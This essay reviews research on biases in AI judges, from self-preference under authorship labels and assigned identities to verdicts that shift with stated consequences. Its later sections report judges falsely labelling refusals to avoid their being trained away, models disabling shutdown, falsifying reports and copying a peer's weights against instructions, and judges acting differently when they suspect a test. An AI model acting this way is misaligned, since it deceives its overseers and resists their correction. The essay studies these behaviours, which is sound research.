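For the labelled experiment, the researchers paired each judge's own selections with other models' selections that the judge had scored almost equally without knowing which model had made them. The average marks in a pair differed by at most 0.25 points, and the marks on each criterion by at most 1. Each judge had 40 pairs and scored one selection at a time. The prompt described the selection either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", and did not name any model.

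| Who really made the selection | Average mark when labelled the judge's own | Average mark when labelled another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label moved the average mark by 0.43 points and affected every criterion, from 0.29 points for coherence to 0.57 for dimensionality. Who actually wrote the text changed the mark by only 0.02 points, but this mainly confirms that the matching worked, because the researchers had chosen selections that the judge already scored equally. More importantly, the label had the same effect whether it was true or false. This is good evidence for the part of the identity account about text a judge is told it wrote.

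All ten judges gave higher marks under the "own" label, but not in the same way. The table compares six of them. Its last three columns show how far each of the two labels moved the marks from the judge's blind scores, and the difference between those two shifts.

| Judge | Blind marks: own minus others' | Change when labelled own | Change when labelled another's | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −0.90 | +0.13 | −0.52 | 0.65 |
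| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.21 | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.86 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4.3 | −0.67 | +0.13 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.51 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.04 | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |

Six of the ten judges raised marks under one label and lowered them under the other. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised marks for selections labelled as their own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered marks for selections labelled as another model's. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had marked its own selections down the most without labels, yet it responded most strongly to them. The labels evidently don't just amplify a preference the judge already shows without them.

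Two things other than partiality could explain this effect. The prompt with the "own" label told the judge that it had picked these sentences earlier "as most useful" for a story, so it may have given them a high mark just to be consistent. The penalty under the "other" label could apply to AI work in general, because that label mentions a language model and the blind prompt doesn't. A label that credited a human editor would help test this. If judges penalised the editor's selections too, they would be marking down anyone else's work, but if they didn't, the penalty would be specific to AI.

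### Research proposals

The KAIST researchers repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals that the ten models had written. Claude Haiku 4.5, which wasn't one of the judges, first rewrote them all in a uniform style. The judges then scored them from 1 to 10 without being told who wrote them, and the researchers formed 85 pairs with similar scores.

| Score | Effect of the "own" label, in points |
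|---|---|
| Overall | +0.20 |
| Novelty | +0.24 |
| Excitement | +0.21 |
| Expected effectiveness | +0.05 (not statistically significant) |
| Feasibility | −0.12 |

A judge that only added a bonus to anything labelled as its own would not lower the feasibility score. The label may have made proposals seem bolder, and people often expect a bolder plan to be harder to carry out. If so, the judge was applying expectations about its own ideas. But the effect was small, and with five scores tested, a p-value of 0.016 could be due to chance.

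The lower feasibility score doesn't rule out a goal. If a funder went by the overall score, a judge that wanted its own proposal to win could mark it down on feasibility, because the proposal's overall score rose anyway.

### Model names and reputations

Labels that name real models have another problem, because those models have reputations. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 write a blog post for each of ten titles. The same three models then picked the best post for each title, with the posts unlabeled, correctly labeled or falsely labeled.

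All three judges picked a post more often when it carried Claude's name and less often when it carried Gemini's, even when Gemini was the judge. Gemini picked its own posts 45.3% of the time when they had no names, 11.3% when they carried its own name, and 51.4% when they carried Claude's. A judge with the goal of promoting posts under its own name would have picked them more often with that name than without it.

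Claude picked its own posts more often when they carried its name (60%, up from 46.7%), which looks like self-preference. But the other two judges also picked Claude's posts most often when the posts had true names, so Claude's good reputation could also explain its choice. The study used only 30 posts, and its claim that judges favoured posts they believed to be their own doesn't match its main examples, in which the preferred posts carried a rival's name.

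More recent evidence on names is mixed. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had three newer judges mark four documents he had written, on a scale from 0 to 10. Only the filename changed, for example from "Document.md" to "Document_from_Claude.md". Each judge marked each version 152 times. Compared with its rivals' names, a judge's own family name changed the average mark by +0.05 points for Gemini 4 Argon, −0.04 for GPT-6.1 Sol and −0.10 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Claude's average combined much larger effects in opposite directions, as its own name lowered the mark of a book extract by 0.56 points and raised that of an exam answer by 0.75.

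Popov then repeated the test on 90 texts written by models from the three judges' families. This time, when a text from a judge's own family carried the judge's name, Gemini scored it 0.16 points higher and GPT 0.02 points higher, while the name had no reliable effect on Claude's scores. All three judges scored texts with human names 0.11 to 0.13 points higher than texts with model names. This supports the suspicion that part of the penalty in the KAIST study was for AI work in general.

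Popov may have found so little favour for a judge's own name for several reasons. A judge can take a filename that mentions Claude to mean "mine" only if it identifies itself as Claude, whereas "your own selection" doesn't require it to know its name. "From Claude" could also mean that Claude sent the document. How the judge receives the name also matters. Claude's name raised the exam answer's mark from 3.56 to 4.25 when the filename was part of the prompt, but lowered it from 4.77 to 4.49 in a smaller test with an uploaded file.

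### Telling a model which model it is

In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) changed what a model was told about its own identity, rather than the label on a text. Most of their experiments used a word-association task. The model received 16 words, half good ("love", "success") and half bad ("war", "failure"), and had to write one of two model names after each. They measured the share of words that the model assigned in its own favour, by giving good words to itself or bad words to the rival. A share of 50% means no preference on average.

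On the public ChatGPT website, GPT-4o assigned 90% of the words in its own favour against Claude and 98% against Gemini. The preference vanished when the researchers used the API, which lets other software use the model. They suspected that the difference came from the system prompt, instructions placed before the conversation. The website's system prompt apparently begins with a statement that the model is ChatGPT, but their API requests had no system prompt. When they asked GPT-4o through the API which version of Claude it was, it usually replied that it was "based on Claude 2.0".

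They then added a one-line system prompt that stated either the model's true identity or the rival's.

| Identity in the system prompt | GPT-4o's preference for GPT over Gemini | GPT-4o's preference for GPT over Claude |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 51.3% |
| ChatGPT | 94.3% | 91.2% |
| The rival | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Without an identity, GPT-4o's preferences averaged near 50%, but it still took sides in individual conversations. Against Claude, it favoured GPT in 120 conversations and Claude in 118, and was evenly split in only 2. The researchers had balanced the order of the two names, so a habit of giving the good words to whichever name came first could have produced this result. Telling GPT-4o its identity gave its preference a consistent direction.

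Gemini 2.0 Flash also shifted towards the assigned identity, but not always completely. When the system prompt identified the model as ChatGPT, it still assigned 55.6% of the words in Gemini's favour. It may not have fully adopted the false identity, since 44% of its answers in a similar task with words such as "mine" and "theirs" still linked Gemini with itself. When the prompt identified it as Claude, that figure fell to 4% and its preference for Gemini over Claude fell to 12%. Four open models shifted in the same direction, and three came to prefer the rival.

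Reputation can't explain all of this. Lehr and colleagues invented a model called Kingo, so neither GPT-4o nor Gemini could have learned anything about its reputation. When the researchers told each model that it was Kingo, GPT-4o assigned 99.9% of the words in Kingo's favour and Gemini assigned 94.5%.

### Advice about products

The word-association task is very different from judging an answer, so Lehr and colleagues also asked the models for advice. In one scenario, a hospital was considering a medical chatbot built on one of the models. The hospital's brief included a sales representative's claims that this model was safer and reasoned better than the one behind a competing product. The judge answered four questions about safety on seven-point scales. The table gives the average ratings, where higher means safer.

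| Judge | Identity in the system prompt | Chatbot built on GPT | Chatbot built on Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ChatGPT | 4.77 | 4.61 |
| GPT-4o | Gemini | 4.57 | 5.12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini | 3.90 | 3.84 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | ChatGPT | 3.97 | 3.64 |

GPT-4o gave the higher safety rating to the chatbot built on whichever model GPT-4o was told it was. Gemini rated the two chatbots about equally under its true identity, but favoured the GPT chatbot when Gemini was told it was ChatGPT.

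The other scenarios involved security software built on one of the models and a job candidate who praised one model and dismissed another. Across all three scenarios, the judges favoured the option that matched their assigned identity in 20 of 24 tests. GPT-4o did so in all 12 of its tests and Gemini in 8 of its 12. Gemini showed no clear preference in three tests and favoured the rival in one. Changing the assigned identity shifted the preference in the expected direction in all 12 pairs of tests, and the shift was statistically significant in 11.

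Most differences were less than a quarter of a point. But the ratings varied little from one conversation to the next, so even a small difference could decide a close choice. If we draw a random rating for each option, the option that matches the judge's assigned identity wins about 66% of the time.

Instructions to be "neutral and unbiased" made little difference. In the six decision experiments where Lehr and colleagues tried them, the matching option's share of wins fell only from 66.1% to 64.9%. In the word-association task, GPT-4o's preference for GPT over Gemini fell from 94.3% to 83.5%, and it more often refused to do the task. Gemini's preference for itself over GPT barely changed.

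### Priming and role-play

Lehr and colleagues conclude that the models have a basic association between "self" and "good", which attaches to whatever identity they are given. They argue against two other explanations. One is priming, in which merely seeing a name makes the model respond to it more favourably. The other is role-play, in which the model behaves as it expects a character called ChatGPT would.

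To test for priming, they told each model which model it was *not*. "You are not ChatGPT" contains the same name as "You are ChatGPT", so the two should have similar effects if only exposure to the name matters. Their effects differed, but the results also varied with the wording, as GPT-4o's preference for GPT over Gemini shows.

| Version of the denial | System prompt said it was not ChatGPT | System prompt said it was not Gemini |
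|---|---|---|
| First | 41.8% | 77.1% |
| Second | 50.4% | 37.8% |
| Third | 44.4% | 81.6% |

If assigned identity drives the preference, the left-hand figure should be lower, as it was for the first and third versions. For the second it was higher, as priming predicts. Gemini's results were also mixed. Priming alone can't explain the main findings, although Lehr and colleagues accept that it may contribute. The Kingo test doesn't distinguish priming from identity, because its prompt introduced the name and the identity together. A prompt that said "You are not Kingo" would have separated them.

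Their case against role-play is weaker. They argue that a model only playing a role would have become neutral when the prompt asked it to. But the prompt still told the model that it was ChatGPT, made by OpenAI, and the role of a company's assistant may include thinking well of the company's products. Failure to follow such an instruction also doesn't show that a bias is deep. Judges still showed position bias after Zheng and colleagues told them to ignore the order of the answers, and nobody takes this as evidence of a self.

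Lehr and colleagues also ran the word task with pronouns instead of model names. Even without a system prompt, GPT-4o assigned 99.9% of the words in favour of "I", "me" and "myself" over "they", "not me" and "other". Gemini's figure was 78.0%. The researchers argue that this can't be role-play, because no one had assigned a role. But a chat model without a system prompt still has a default role, since post-training taught it to answer as an assistant.

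The pronouns in the list also may not refer to the model. People often write about themselves more kindly than about others, so a model could learn to associate "me" with good words just by learning how people use English. Lehr and colleagues suggest a similar origin for the bias. If they are right, the bias is closer to a learned standard or an error than to a goal, because an association between words doesn't have to serve any outcome.

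Assigning the judge an unusual character could help distinguish this association from role-play. Suppose a researcher told a judge that it was Kingo, a model famous for being hard on its own work, and then showed it a text labelled as Kingo's. The judge should mark the text down if it is playing the role, but should still tend to mark it up if it has a fixed association between "self" and "good".

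Reputation probably matters too. It can't explain the results with Kingo or the unnamed labels in the KAIST study, but Saraf and colleagues found that it could outweigh any preference Gemini had for its own name. In an experiment that uses only famous model names, a model can therefore appear self-interested because its name is well regarded.

### Who benefits from the bias?

When the system prompt told GPT-4o that it was Gemini, it recommended the Gemini chatbot more strongly than it had ever recommended the GPT one. If GPT-4o had a lasting goal of getting people to use GPT models, it should have favoured the GPT chatbot whatever name the prompt gave it.

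In the ratings from Lehr and colleagues, a random rating of the GPT medical chatbot beats a random rating of the other chatbot 59.9% of the time when GPT-4o, the judge, is told that it is ChatGPT, and 9.2% of the time when it is told that it is Gemini. If half of all hospitals used each prompt, the GPT chatbot would win about 35% of the comparisons. GPT-4o's bias would then benefit the other chatbot overall, and anyone who can edit the system prompt could redirect the bias with one sentence.

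A defender of the goal reading can reply that GPT-4o was misled. Suppose hospital staff mistakenly tell a man with amnesia that he is Mr Smith. He may start worrying about Mr Smith's savings, because he is still self-interested but wrong about who he is. Similarly, a model could have the goal that "I" should do well, and pursue it on behalf of whichever model the prompt says it is. The reversals are strong evidence against a goal of benefiting one particular model, but we would expect them if the goal were tied to an assigned identity.

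The man still differs from the model because he will go back to protecting his own savings once he learns who he is, and what he does today can benefit him next year. A model that takes its identity from the prompt can favour ChatGPT in one conversation and Gemini in the next, so its bias doesn't reliably build up an advantage for either. The results are therefore poor evidence that a model is working for its own long-term survival. Lehr and colleagues warn that future models might bring a bias towards their own operation into tasks where they pursue goals, but they also say that their results don't imply agency.

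In ordinary use, however, the bias may nearly always favour the same company, because a company normally tells its chatbot the chatbot's real name. The effect on a customer who asks which product to buy is much the same whether the bias comes from loyalty to the company, from playing a role or from an association between words.

None of these label experiments included a case where a high rating would be bad for the identity the judge favoured, so they can't show whether the judge has a goal tied to that identity or merely associates "self" with "good".

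## Testing whether verdicts serve an outcome

A high score usually helps the model that receives it, but not always. A company might deploy its highest-scoring model, or it might shut down any model that scores too well on a test of hacking ability. A researcher can therefore test a judge for a goal by keeping an answer and its stated author the same and changing only what a high score will lead to.

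### A worked example

Suppose four judges each mark the same answer out of 10 under four prompts. Each prompt attributes the answer to either the judge's own model or an unrelated one, and states that developers will either keep or retire a model that scores highly. The marks below are invented. With no stated consequence, all four judges would give the answer 7.0, except that the judge with the fixed bonus would give it 7.6 when it was attributed to that judge's own model.

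| Invented judge | Own model, high score keeps it | Other model, high score keeps it | Own model, high score retires it | Other model, high score retires it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a fixed bonus to its own model's answers | 7.6 | 7.0 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| Wants its own model to stay in service | 7.6 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| Wants every model to stay in service | 7.6 | 7.6 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Is lenient whenever the prompt mentions a consequence | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 |

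The judge with the fixed bonus adds 0.6 points to its own model's score whatever the consequence. The judge whose goal is to keep its own model in service adds 0.6 points when a high score keeps the model and subtracts 0.6 when a low score does. A researcher who tested only prompts in which a high score keeps the model could not tell these two judges apart, or tell the judge that protects every model from the one that is merely lenient.

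A real judge could have both a fixed bias and a goal. Let $T$ be the lead that the judge gives its own model over the other one. The same arithmetic as in the order-swap test separates the two parts:

$$\text{fixed part} = \frac{T_{\text{keep}}+T_{\text{retire}}}{2} \qquad \text{part that follows the outcome} = \frac{T_{\text{keep}}-T_{\text{retire}}}{2}$$

Suppose a judge gives its own model a lead of 0.8 points when a high score keeps the model and 0.2 when a high score retires it. The fixed part of the lead is 0.5 points, and the part that follows the outcome adds or subtracts 0.3. The judge favours its own model in both cases, but some of that favouritism serves an outcome. So a goal can show up as a bias that weakens when a high score retires the model, as well as one that reverses.

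Researchers have run parts of this experiment, but none of the studies below filled all four cells.

### Judges that know a low score has consequences

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three open models label 1,520 fixed responses as safe or unsafe. The responses included careful answers, polite refusals, subtly harmful answers and openly harmful ones. The system prompt either mentioned no consequence or included one of three: low-scoring models would be retrained, low-scoring models would be permanently retired, or high-scoring models would be deployed to millions of users.

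The judges became somewhat more lenient when a consequence was stated. The largest shift on the two safety benchmarks came from DeepSeek-R1-32B, which flagged 33.1% of one set of subtly harmful answers when no consequence was stated and 23.3% when told that high scores led to wider deployment. The study reports average drops of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points for each judge and consequence. Its detailed results for the two safety benchmarks give smaller averages, between 0.3 and 2.6 points, though all nine still show more leniency. Of the 72 comparisons behind these nine averages, 46 moved towards leniency, 16 moved towards strictness and 10 did not change.

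Manan Gupta and colleagues expected the promise of deployment to make judges stricter, and they call the result a paradox. It is less puzzling given that a high score helps the model under evaluation in all three conditions, either by sparing it or by promoting it. A judge that wanted to help the model should therefore be lenient in all three, but so should a judge that is lenient whenever the prompt sounds serious. The study has no condition in which a high safety score gets a model retired, which would distinguish the two kinds of judge.

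The study also lacks a neutral control. Its baseline prompt was one short sentence, and no condition added an equally serious statement that mentioned no consequence. Some of the shift could have occurred with any added context.

The study's MT-Bench results count against both mercy and protection as explanations. MT-Bench, the third benchmark, consists of ordinary questions, so a refusal there is a poor answer but hardly a dangerous one. All three judges called these refusals unsafe more often when the prompt mentioned consequences. DeepSeek-V3's rate rose from 55.0% to 66.3% under the threat of permanent withdrawal. A judge that had become lenient, or that wanted to spare the model, should have called them unsafe less often. The added sentence may have changed what the judges counted as unsafe.

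A judge might also just follow hints. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) measures how far a remark in the prompt sways judges that inspect the record of another AI agent's work. Remarks that asserted a finding swayed them far more than remarks that asked them to check for it, and had the most effect when the prompt credited them to an expert in the field. On four of five datasets, the judges were easier to push towards severity than leniency, since remarks asserting failure overturned more correct verdicts than matched remarks asserting success.

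The results in *Context Over Content* are hard to explain as judges simply following hints in the prompt. The prompt that mentioned withdrawing the model called the evaluation a "critical safety audit", which if anything hints at strictness, yet the judges became more lenient on average. But the mention of withdrawal could itself act as a hint to spare the model. Reversing the consequence while keeping the prompt's tone the same would help rule this out.

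### Reversing the consequence

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, did reverse it. They used 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds. Some instructions concerned experiments meant to distress AI models, and others concerned mass surveillance. A judge had to decide whether the model had followed its operator's instructions. The correct label was always "non-compliant", because the model had refused in every transcript.

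According to the standard prompt, developers would use transcripts labelled non-compliant as negative examples, to discourage similar behaviour in future models. A truthful label would therefore help train the refusals away. In the reversed prompt, transcripts labelled compliant would become the negative examples, so a truthful label would no longer have that effect. A third prompt did not mention how the labels would be used. Each judge made 90 calls under each prompt.

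The transcripts and the question were the same under every prompt. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls under the standard prompt, 16.7% under the reversed prompt and 27.8% when the prompt stated no consequence. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls under the standard prompt and 3.3% under the reversed one.

This result is the strongest evidence so far that a judge's verdict can depend on its consequences. A fixed error can't explain the result, because it would produce about the same error rate under both prompts. General leniency can't explain it either, because "compliant" sounds like the kinder label, and a lenient judge should have chosen it whichever label the developers planned to punish.

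Another possible explanation is that the consequence sentence changed how the judge interpreted the labels. If developers use "non-compliant" transcripts to discourage behaviour, a judge might take "non-compliant" to mean "bad behaviour" and so label a principled refusal "compliant". Under the reversed prompt, "compliant" would mean bad behaviour, so the judge would label the same refusal "non-compliant". The judge would then be applying a standard of good conduct in both cases, without caring what happens to future models.

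Lynch and colleagues tested a tighter rubric, which stated that a model that refuses is non-compliant even if its reasons are ethical. Under the standard consequence, Mythos Preview's error rate fell from 85.6% to 6.7%, and the other Claude judges' rates fell to between 6.7% and 23.3%. Much of the mislabelling therefore depended on an ambiguous question. But several judges did not switch to the correct label. Mythos Preview returned no valid label in 75.6% of calls, mostly because it deliberately refused. A judge's refusal also fails to supply the negative example, so it can serve the same outcome as a false label without a false statement. Opus 4.8, by contrast, gave the correct label in 92.2% of calls.

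The judges also received the original rubric with an explicit option to decline. The Claude judges mostly declined, but under the standard consequence some still gave the wrong label, from 4.4% of calls for Mythos Preview to 26.7% for Sonnet 4.6. Under the reversed consequence, these errors fell to 3.3% or less. Because the judges could decline, a forced choice between two labels can't explain the errors they still made.

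So some Claude judges seem to have a goal in the sense used here, at least under these prompts. The goal is to preserve a kind of behaviour rather than to favour their own answers. Every transcript featured a Claude model, so the experiment can't show whether the judges were protecting a value or their own model family. Adding transcripts in which a GPT or Gemini model refuses on the same ethical grounds would distinguish the two. If the judges mislabelled those refusals just as often, they would be defending the refusal regardless of which model made it. It would also help to include transcripts where the correct label is "compliant" and the judge could protect future models' behaviour only by falsely labelling the transcript as not compliant.

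Judges from other developers made far fewer errors under the standard prompt: 14.4% for Kimi K2.6, 12.2% for DeepSeek V4, 11.1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This doesn't show that they are safer judges in general, because Lynch and colleagues chose behaviour that Claude models tend to defend and did not search equally for issues that might sway the other models' verdicts.

### Protecting other models

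In the mislabelling experiment, the judge's verdict affects future training. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, study a more direct threat, the shutdown of another model. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They never asked a model to protect anyone and only told it about its past dealings with a "peer" model. All eight acted to protect the peer in some way, for example by introducing errors into their reports or disabling the shutdown process. The behaviour was stronger towards cooperative peers, with rates of up to 99%, but also occurred with peers that the model recognised as uncooperative.

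*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of these models, describes one of the scenarios, in which the model scores 20 of a peer's outputs against a benchmark and the company retires the peer if the score is too low. The outputs are poor by design, so an honest judge has to fail the peer. In different versions, the model's files record a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10 for its past work with the peer. The replication mostly found the same trend as the original study, with models protecting trusted peers more, though the rates sometimes differed considerably.

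A uniform habit of leniency explains this trend poorly, because it wouldn't vary with the relationship. A learned standard might still explain part of the trend, since a judge could take a good working relationship as a sign of competence and grade doubtful answers more generously.

The replication also replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose his job after a low score. Across four models, misbehaviour did not differ significantly between the human and AI conditions. With about 50 runs per condition, the test could have missed a modest difference, but the result gives no support to the idea that models are loyal to other AIs in particular. It fits both a judge that wants to spare anyone from harm and a judge that is lenient whenever a low score would hurt somebody, because a high score always saves the peer in these scenarios. Here too, the replication did not include a condition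 where a high score gets the peer shut down.

The best evidence for a goal comes from scenarios that involve no scoring. In one, a model has to move files off a server before the server shuts down, and its instructions cover only files updated in 2025 or later. The weights of a peer model, the numbers that make up that trained model, date from 2024, but some models copied them anyway. A scoring bias would not explain the copying, so a model that both inflated a peer's score and copied the peer's weights would be acting in two different ways to preserve the peer.

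But some of this may be poor task performance. In the Qwen3.5 family, protective behaviour tended to decline as models grew from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, though not smoothly. A small model that moves the wrong file may have misread its instructions. The smallest model often failed to look up its history with the peer until the researchers added a reminder.

### Conflicts of interest and awareness of testing

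The Claude judges in the mislabelling study could act on a value, but whether a judge acts on its own behalf is a separate question. The closest test of that predates the study. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents an Anthropic tool that writes test scenarios for a chosen behaviour, runs them and has a model score the results. One of its four example behaviours is self-preferential bias, defined as knowingly choosing options that favour oneself when one should be neutral. In a typical scenario, a model is shown several research abstracts of similar quality, told that it wrote one of them, and asked to pick the best.

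They compared four Claude models and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased, which matches an earlier test in that model's system card, the report that Anthropic publishes with a new model. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4 more reasoning, its bias fell, with the largest drop between the medium and high settings. The bias fell because Sonnet 4 more often identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option, not because it chose more evenly among the abstracts.

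Stepping aside doesn't show that a model has an interest in the outcome. People write a great deal about when judges and referees should step aside, and a model can learn that rule without wanting anything for itself. A judge that wanted its own work to win would do better to keep quiet and vote for it, so this result counts somewhat against such a goal in Sonnet 4, at least when it reasons at length.

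Favouritism can rise or fall with more reasoning, depending on the model. In the replication of the peer study, protective behaviour increased with reasoning effort in Gemini 3 Flash and decreased in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. Reasoning gives a model more chance to notice a rule about fairness, but also to work out what effect its verdict will have.

All of these results are harder to interpret if the judge suspects a test, because it may then not believe the stated consequence or may behave as it thinks the testers want. In *Bloom*, Sonnet 4.5 showed less self-preference in conversations where it seemed aware of being evaluated. When Isha Gupta and colleagues removed the conversations that scored high on awareness, lack of realism or other flaws, the measured bias rose slightly. Tests may therefore understate self-preference in ordinary use. The correlation doesn't prove that awareness suppressed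 the bias, because a clumsy scenario could both reveal the test and fail to elicit the bias.

Awareness alone would not easily produce the reversal that Lynch and colleagues found, since their two prompts described the same kind of pipeline and differed in which label the developers would punish. A judge could still have treated the exercise as a test of its ethics and given the answer it thought an ethical model should give. To check this, researchers would have to give the judge a grading job that it has no reason to doubt and in which the labels are actually used.

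### Whether judges mention the consequence

Monitoring would be easy if a judge wrote that the consequence had changed its verdict. Manan Gupta and colleagues searched DeepSeek-R1-32B's written reasoning for words such as "retrain", "shut down" and "millions of users". They report no matches in 4,560 judgements made under the consequence prompts, and conclude that reading a judge's reasoning would not reveal the bias.

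A count of exactly zero is surprising, because the search list also included "consequence" and "production", which a judge might well use when discussing an answer about making drugs, for example. The search may have missed text that was there. A judge can also refer to the stakes in words that aren't on any list. *Value Leakage* (2026) uses a finer method for the related problem of whether graders admit that model names influenced their choices. A second model sorts each grader's messages by whether the grader admits the influence, visibly uses a name without admitting it, only mentions the names, or does none of these.

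In the mislabelling study, some judges stated the motive. In one transcript, Sonnet 4.6 wrote, "If I mark this NON_COMPLIANT, it becomes a negative training example". In another case, under the tight rubric, Opus 4.6 acknowledged that the refusal was technically non-compliant but objected to what the pipeline would do with that label. This makes it unlikely that the judge had only misunderstood the question. When the prompt stated no consequence, the judges gave different reasons for the wrong labels that Lynch and colleagues inspected, usually that the model had complied with some higher rule.

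The peer study's replication found similar openness in a different task. When Kimi K2.5 copied a peer's weights against instructions, another model classified 99% of Kimi's reasoning transcripts as noting the conflict and offering a justification.

Written reasons are weak evidence by themselves, because a model's account of its reasoning can be wrong or incomplete. They are stronger evidence in the mislabelling study because the labels changed in the direction one would expect from the reasons. Verdicts are harder to interpret when the judge's reasons don't mention the stakes, and only comparing verdicts across conditions can show whether the stakes mattered.

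### Consistent errors

Another way to look for goals is to ask how consistent a model's errors are. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked models the same questions many times, usually at least 30, and divided the errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the spread of its answers around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance. Suppose a judge should give a verdict of 1 but gives 0 in 70% of repeated trials. Its average is 0.3, so its squared bias is 0.7², or 0.49. Its variance is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, so its total error is 0.70 and its error-incoherence is 0.21/0.70, or 30%. A judge that was wrong every time would have an error-incoherence of zero.

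Hägele and colleagues tested models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk, but did not measure judges. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were as inconsistent as those of smaller models or more so, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems doing hard tasks will probably fail erratically more often than they fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal.

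Their argument treats bias as "consistent pursuit of the wrong goal" and variance as the absence of one. Erratic failure is some evidence against a stable goal, but a judge can err consistently without having a goal. For example, suppose a judge always picks the second slot. If a researcher always puts the better answer first, the judge is wrong every time and its error-incoherence is 0%. If she randomises the order, it is wrong half the time and its error-incoherence is 50%. The judge follows the same rule in both cases, so the difference comes only from the researcher's procedure.

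A goal can also produce inconsistent errors. Opus 4.8 mislabelled 74.4% of the refusals under the standard consequence and 3.3% under the reversed one. If we assume that these rates were the same for every transcript and that all its other labels were correct, its error-incoherence would be 26% under the standard prompt alone and 61% over an even mixture of the two prompts. Most of its error over the mixture would then look like noise, although the labels under both prompts favoured the same outcome.

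## What the answer means for relying on a judge

Suppose a company uses a judge to train a customer-service chatbot. The chatbot learns to write whatever the judge scores highly, so someone has to check the judge. If the company gives that job to a second model, someone has to check the second model too.

### Does the judge need aligning too?

An online discussion of *A Proposal for AI Alignment Using Directly Opposing Models* sets out this objection. The proposal adds two models to the one being trained. One earns rewards for getting the trained model punished, the other for getting it rewarded, and a judge decides when they disagree. A critic replied that the proposal assumes an aligned judge. If developers know how to align a judge, they can align the trained model the same way, without the rest of the proposal. If they don't, they need a second judge to check that the first is aligned,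 a third to check the second, and so on.

The proposal's author answered that the final judge is a person. A trained model judges in the person's place only early in training. The two opposed models save the person time, because the person has to settle only the points on which they disagree. The critic still objected to using a model as the judge early on, and also doubted that people are aligned with one another.

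The objection is strongest if the judge might have goals of its own. Such a judge could give honest verdicts on the cases people check and dishonest ones elsewhere, so no number of correct verdicts would show that it is safe to trust.

Defenders can reply that the regress stops at a judge that has a pattern of errors but no goals. The owner of a bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy can test it once with a known weight and subtract two kilos from then on. This works because the scale's error is the same whether or not anyone is checking.

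*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) defends an important part of this reply. The essay addresses Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who have long argued that AI alignment is very hard. Barnett argues that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person. He predicted that people would soon be able to ask its successors whether an outcome was good and use the answers as an adequate "human value function". He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, and on this view a judge doesn't need good motives as long as it has good judgement.

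Barnett says the MIRI researchers reply that they never doubted an AI would understand human values, and that the hard part is getting it to care about them. He accepts that this is a separate problem, but argues that MIRI also expected specifying human values to be hard. He quotes a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task".

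Both sides could be right about language-model judges. A judge may provide a usable standard without caring about it, and a model trained on its verdicts might still not adopt that standard.

Barnett also says that an AI that merely understands human values may be useless as a value function, because it might lie or stay silent. In the mislabelling study by Lynch and colleagues, some Claude judges gave false labels when a true one would have helped to train away principled refusals, and under a stricter rubric Claude Mythos Preview mostly declined to answer. So before developers rely on Barnett's argument for a particular judge, they need evidence that it reports its assessments honestly on the kind of case it will judge.

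*Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, a fictional dialogue about the same dispute, compares a language model to a captured alien who learns to act in human plays. Her performance gives little assurance about what she would do if she were more intelligent. A commenter objects that this comparison assumes a hidden agent inside the model, with goals separate from those of the characters it plays. Experiments can partly answer whether this is true of judges, and the answer differs from one bias to another. Position bias does not suggest a hidden agent, but the mislabelling results are at least compatible with one.

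### Matching the remedy to the bias

| If the bias is | A suitable remedy | How the remedy can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed error | Measure the error and correct for it | The error may be larger on answers unlike those in the test |
| A learned standard | Rewrite the rubric, add scored examples or retrain the judge | The judge may apply the wrong standard more consistently |
| In service of a goal | Keep the judge away from cases where the goal is at stake | The judge may work around the correction |

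Showing each pair in both orders is a good remedy for position bias, but the two verdicts often conflict. In *Who Judges Matters*, judges named a different winner after a swap on 55.4% of pairs, and Gemma judges did so on 78.8%. Random error alone is unlikely to explain Gemma's figure. If a judge prefers one answer and picks it with probability $p$ in each order, the chance that its two verdicts conflict is $2p(1-p)$, which is never more than 50%.

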